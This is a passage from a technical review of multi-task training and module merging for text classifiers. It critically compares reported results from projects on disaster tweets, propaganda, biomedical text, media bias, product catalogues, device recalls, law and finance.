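On Mistral, the three standard methods scored 0.2 to 1.3 points below joint training. On Phi-3 they scored above it, but only because joint training had made the model worse than the original. The methods also rank differently on the two models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is the closest task here to text classification. On it, TIES lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.8 and raised Mistral's from 82.2 to 87.6.

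The best results came when Su and colleagues sorted the training texts into ten clusters by similarity, then trained and merged one module per cluster instead of 256 modules for individual tasks. Breaking all the modules down into shared components before adding them up contributed only another 0.1 or 0.2 points. Some of the gain from clustering may come from having fewer modules to average, since each module keeps 10% of its strength in an average of ten but only 0.4% in an average of 256.

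These benchmarks measure how well merged models handle new tasks. It is harder for a merged encoder to stay accurate on the tasks it was fine-tuned for. Tian and colleagues tested this with aerial images, and the performance of equal-weight averaging collapsed when the number of tasks rose from five to fifteen. AdapterFusion avoids this problem because it combines the modules' outputs, not their weights.

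## Reports from applied projects

When companies and research teams train one model on several real classification tasks, accuracy usually improves most on the smallest datasets, while it falls on some of the larger ones. The reports rarely show why. For example, a 2026 study of disaster tweets attributes a decline to negative transfer, but ordinary overfitting could also have caused it.

### A falling score on disaster tweets

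In *HUMAID-NER*, Ali, Basir and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder on 60,000 tweets to sort each tweet into one of ten kinds of message, such as reports of deaths and injuries, and to mark entities such as places, casualty figures and requests for aid. With BERT-large and fixed task weights, the F1 score for event classification peaked at 0.748 in the third pass over the data and fell to 0.734 by the fifteenth. Entity recognition rose from 0.711 to 0.873 in the same run.

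Ali and colleagues call this negative transfer. They argue that entity recognition dominates the updates because each tweet gives it up to 2,688 training signals (128 tokens times 21 labels), compared with one for the event. But their formula averages the entity loss over the tokens, so more tokens don't by themselves produce a larger gradient. They acknowledge that they measured no gradients.

Overfitting would produce the same curves. A large encoder that sees the same 43,200 training tweets fifteen times can memorise them, so that its training loss keeps falling while its score on new tweets drops, as happened with event classification. Entity recognition could keep improving because its labels came from an automatic pipeline of word lists, search patterns and an existing entity model, which an encoder copies better with more training. The event labels came from people, whose borderline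 decisions are harder to capture in a rule.

To tell the two explanations apart, one would train the same BERT-large on the event labels alone, with the same tweets, learning rates and number of passes. The part of the decline that comes from sharing is

(joint score at pass 3 − joint score at pass 15) − (single-task score at pass 3 − single-task score at pass 15)

The first bracket is a decline of 1.4 points. Subtracting the single-task model's decline from this gives the amount caused by sharing one model across tasks. The comparison needs several seeds because the published curve comes from one run.

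The single-task run would also provide the missing baseline. The paper cites scores of 0.730 to 0.750 for RoBERTa-large from another study, which used a larger training set of 77,637 tweets. The joint RoBERTa-large with fixed weights scored 0.749, within that range, so there is no sign that it did worse than a separate model.

The two proposed remedies don't establish the cause either. Letting the model learn the weight of each task gave an event F1 of 0.745, slightly lower than with fixed weights. Both learned parameters ended at about 1.26, which gives the tasks equal weight. Freezing the lower 18 of 24 layers after the seventh pass raised event F1 to 0.761 and lowered entity F1 to 0.841, but training fewer layers also limits overfitting, which could explain the gain in event F1.

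### Five propaganda tasks in two languages

*ProBel* is a more favourable case for sharing one model, because its tasks are unusually closely related. Annotators marked propaganda passages in Arabic and English texts and named the technique used in each. The other labels are derived from these annotations by rule: whether a text contains propaganda, which of 23 techniques it uses, and which of six broader categories those techniques belong to. The model, Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, writes its answers as text. It identifies passages either by inserting tags into the text or by listing the passages.

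The next table gives F1 scores on the English test set, multiplied by 100. The scores in the first row come from three models, one trained only on the yes-or-no task, one on the three classification tasks and one on the two passage formats.

| Training | Propaganda or not | Six categories | 23 techniques | Passages, tagged | Passages, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one group of tasks | 71.1 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 25.5 |
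| English, all five tasks | 71.2 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| English and Arabic, all five tasks | 73.5 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Separate models with classification heads | 74.1 | 42.0 | 35.3 | – | – |

Combining the English tasks helped the model name techniques but made it 3 to 5 points worse at marking passages. Adding the Arabic data recovered most of that loss and accounts for nearly all of the gain on the yes-or-no task. Some of the final model's benefit therefore comes from more examples of the same tasks rather than from combining different tasks. The final model scored within 1.5 points of the more specialised models on the Arabic test set.

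The last row further weakens the case for sharing one model across tasks. Separate copies of the same Qwen model with ordinary classification heads beat the joint model on all three classification tasks in both languages, though by less than a point in Arabic. On the English techniques task, even a separate BERT-base scored 29.3, two points above the joint model. Sharing showed a benefit mainly when the joint model was compared with other models that write out their answers. The main comparisons also come from single runs.

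### Gains that depend on a final fine-tuning step

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Task Learning on BERT for Biomedical Text Mining* (Peng, Chen and Lu, 2020) shows how fine-tuning a shared model on each task can hide its losses in performance. Peng, Chen and Lu trained BlueBERT, a BERT with extra pre-training on medical texts, jointly on four clinical datasets, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each.

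| Clinical dataset | Separate models | Joint model | Joint, then re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (ClinicalSTS) | 84.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Relations between problems and treatments (i2b2) | 76.4 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Entailment (MedNLI) | 84.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Disease names (ShARe/CLEF) | 77.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.9 |

The joint model matched separate models on average only because its large gain on disease names offset losses on the other three datasets. Re-tuning recovered most of those losses.

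Peng, Chen and Lu report similar averages for four biomedical datasets, but those joint scores are unreliable because the same five numbers appear in another table as the results of a different model. After re-tuning, the clinical BlueBERT averaged 80.7 on the clinical tasks when it was trained on all eight datasets together, compared with 81.9 when only the clinical tasks shared a model. The paper does not report variation between seeds, and the similarity test has only 318 pairs.

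*MAGPIE* (Horych, Wessel and colleagues, 2024), which covers media bias detection, has much stronger statistical evidence. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base jointly on 59 tasks with 1.2 million sentences, then fine-tuned it on BABE, a dataset of news sentences that experts had labelled for bias. Over 30 seeds, F1 was 84.1, compared with 80.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points. However, they varied the seed only for the final fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much F1 would change if the joint training were repeated.

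Training on the full collection of tasks helped more than training on a few carefully chosen ones. Joint training gave an F1 of 81.9 with ten random tasks and 82.3 with ten tasks chosen by their gradients. As in *Muppet*, the full collection also contained more data, so the number of tasks may not explain the improvement.

Results were much worse without the final step. Horych and colleagues grouped the tasks into nine families, such as hate speech and gender bias. Training the tasks of one family together lowered average performance in seven of the nine. When they trained pairs of families together, performance on the emotion datasets was on average 6.6% lower than with training within their own family.

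### One model for 1,000 shop catalogues

The largest project used a single model throughout. Wolfe and Lundgaard (2021), in *Exceeding the Limits of Visual-Linguistic Multi-Task Learning*, trained BERT-base to predict product types and categories on many shopping websites. Each website has its own labels, so each prediction task has its own head. The model also received product images, so the results may not fully apply to text-only models.

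The table gives accuracy on the same 100 tasks throughout.

| Model | All 100 tasks | Ten largest | Ten smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 61.5 | 72.3 | 34.4 |
| One model, 100 tasks | 73.3 | 69.3 | 54.4 |
| One model, 1,000 tasks | 75.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 |

Sharing one model across the tasks raised accuracy on the smallest tasks by 20 points or more and lowered it on the largest by 3 to 5 points. Many of these tasks are nearly the same, since clothing shops sort their products in similar ways, so a shop with few labelled products can benefit from the other shops' examples.

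The loss on the largest tasks seems avoidable. In an earlier test with the same 100 tasks, Wolfe and Lundgaard used a sampling schedule that favoured large datasets for longer. The ten largest tasks then averaged 73.8, above the separate models, and the ten smallest still reached 52.9. The final version also has smaller heads, which use less memory but may have reduced accuracy on the large tasks. Lack of encoder capacity is a less likely cause, because replacing BERT-base with BERT-large left the ten largest at 68.8.

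The order of the batches also mattered. When the model trained on each task for just ten batches in a row, training diverged. The paper gives only group averages, so readers can't tell which tasks lost accuracy. The data are private, so no one else can check.

### Recent reports from health, law and finance

In *RecallRisk-BERT*, Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026) show that the same two tasks can help or harm each other depending on the network. They classified 54,165 US medical device recalls by severity (three classes) and cause (nine classes). They compared joint and separate training for an older recurrent network, a plain feed-forward network and PubMedBERT, an encoder pre-trained on medical papers. Each network also received the device's product code and other categorical data. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

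| Network and test | Severity alone | Severity joint | Cause alone | Cause joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, random split | 80.7 | 75.4 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
| Feed-forward, random split | 79.1 | 76.3 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PubMedBERT, random split | 80.6 | 85.2 | 72.6 | 71.0 |
| PubMedBERT, later recalls | 49.4 | 45.8 | 29.2 | 27.8 |

Joint training hurt performance on the severity task and improved it on the cause task in the two older networks, but had the opposite effect in PubMedBERT. A fixed property of the two tasks can't explain this reversal. All runs used a single seed, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

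The last row is more worrying for anyone who plans to use such a model, because the separate models did better on both tasks when Atalay and Yigit-Sert trained on recalls before May 2021 and tested on later ones. One recall event can produce several records, so the random split could have placed nearly identical texts in the training and test sets. The 4.6-point gain on severity under that split may therefore partly reflect better recognition of familiar events.

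Reports from law are less encouraging. *MultiJustice* (2025) used the generative model InternLM2 to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases, and joint training did consistently worse than fine-tuning on each subtask separately. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) trained several legal encoders on tasks based on German traffic law before fine-tuning them. This initial training raised the score of one BERT-base model from 0.456 to 0.599 and lowered that of a smaller model from 0.486 to 0.339. After fine-tuning, the two scored 0.876 and 0.871, so the final scores again showed little of the earlier difference.

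In finance, *A Comparative Analysis of Instruction Fine-Tuning LLMs for Financial Text Classification* (2024) found little difference between joint and separate training of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets, though separate training did better on some of them. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Zhao and Chen, 2024) likewise found that one large model matched two separate ones at recognising a user's intent and extracting the details of the request.

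### Comparing the projects

Each of the seven projects in the next table, including Walmart's product-matching models, lacks at least one of three things: a baseline on the same data, repeated runs of all the training, or a score for every task.

| Project | Separate models on the same data | Repeated runs | Scores by task | Final fine-tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HUMAID-NER* | No | No | Yes | No |
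| *ProBel* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peng, Chen and Lu | Yes | None reported | Yes | With and without |
| *MAGPIE* | Yes, for the target | 30, final stage only | Target; averages for families | Yes |
| Wolfe and Lundgaard | Yes | Joint models only | Averages for groups | No |
| Atalay and Yigit-Sert | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rokon and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Training similar tasks together helps most when they share both their inputs and the meaning of their labels, as in the shop catalogues and the two languages of *ProBel*. A common topic isn't enough, since most of the task families in *MAGPIE* did worse when their own tasks were trained together.

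Tasks with small datasets usually gain from joint training, but not always. Walmart's second-smallest task is matching search queries with product types. Joint training helped ModernBERT on this task but lowered Gemma 2's accuracy from 72.2% to 62.9% and Llama 3's from 74.8% to 64.7%. Both are far larger than ModernBERT, so having more weights didn't prevent the loss. But they were also trained with LoRA for only three passes, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the training method. The same two models gained 14 points on the smallest task.

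### What applied reports can and cannot establish

These projects cover conditions that GLUE doesn't. The device recalls show how a model performs on later data, and the shop catalogues show that one encoder can serve hundreds of customers. Such results can help someone with a similar problem decide whether a joint model is worth trying. But most projects change the data, heads, sampling and training length together, so they can't show whether conflicting updates, overfitting or poor tuning caused a drop in performance.

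Published reports probably also make joint training look better than it is. A team whose joint model fails can keep its separate models, and then has no new system to write about. Several of the unfavourable results above were side findings. *MultiJustice*, which reports one of them, introduces a dataset, and the finance result is in an appendix. The results for the hate-speech and sexism models and for Samsung's mobile encoders appeared in papers that proposed a remedy for the losses.

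Even honest reports can mislead if teams publish only their successes. Suppose joint training has no real effect, and the measured difference between joint and separate models varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If teams publish only gains of more than one point, the average published gain will be about 1.5 points. Many of the gains in applied reports are about that size. This selection could easily account for a one-point gain from a single run, but not for a 20-point gain on small product catalogues.
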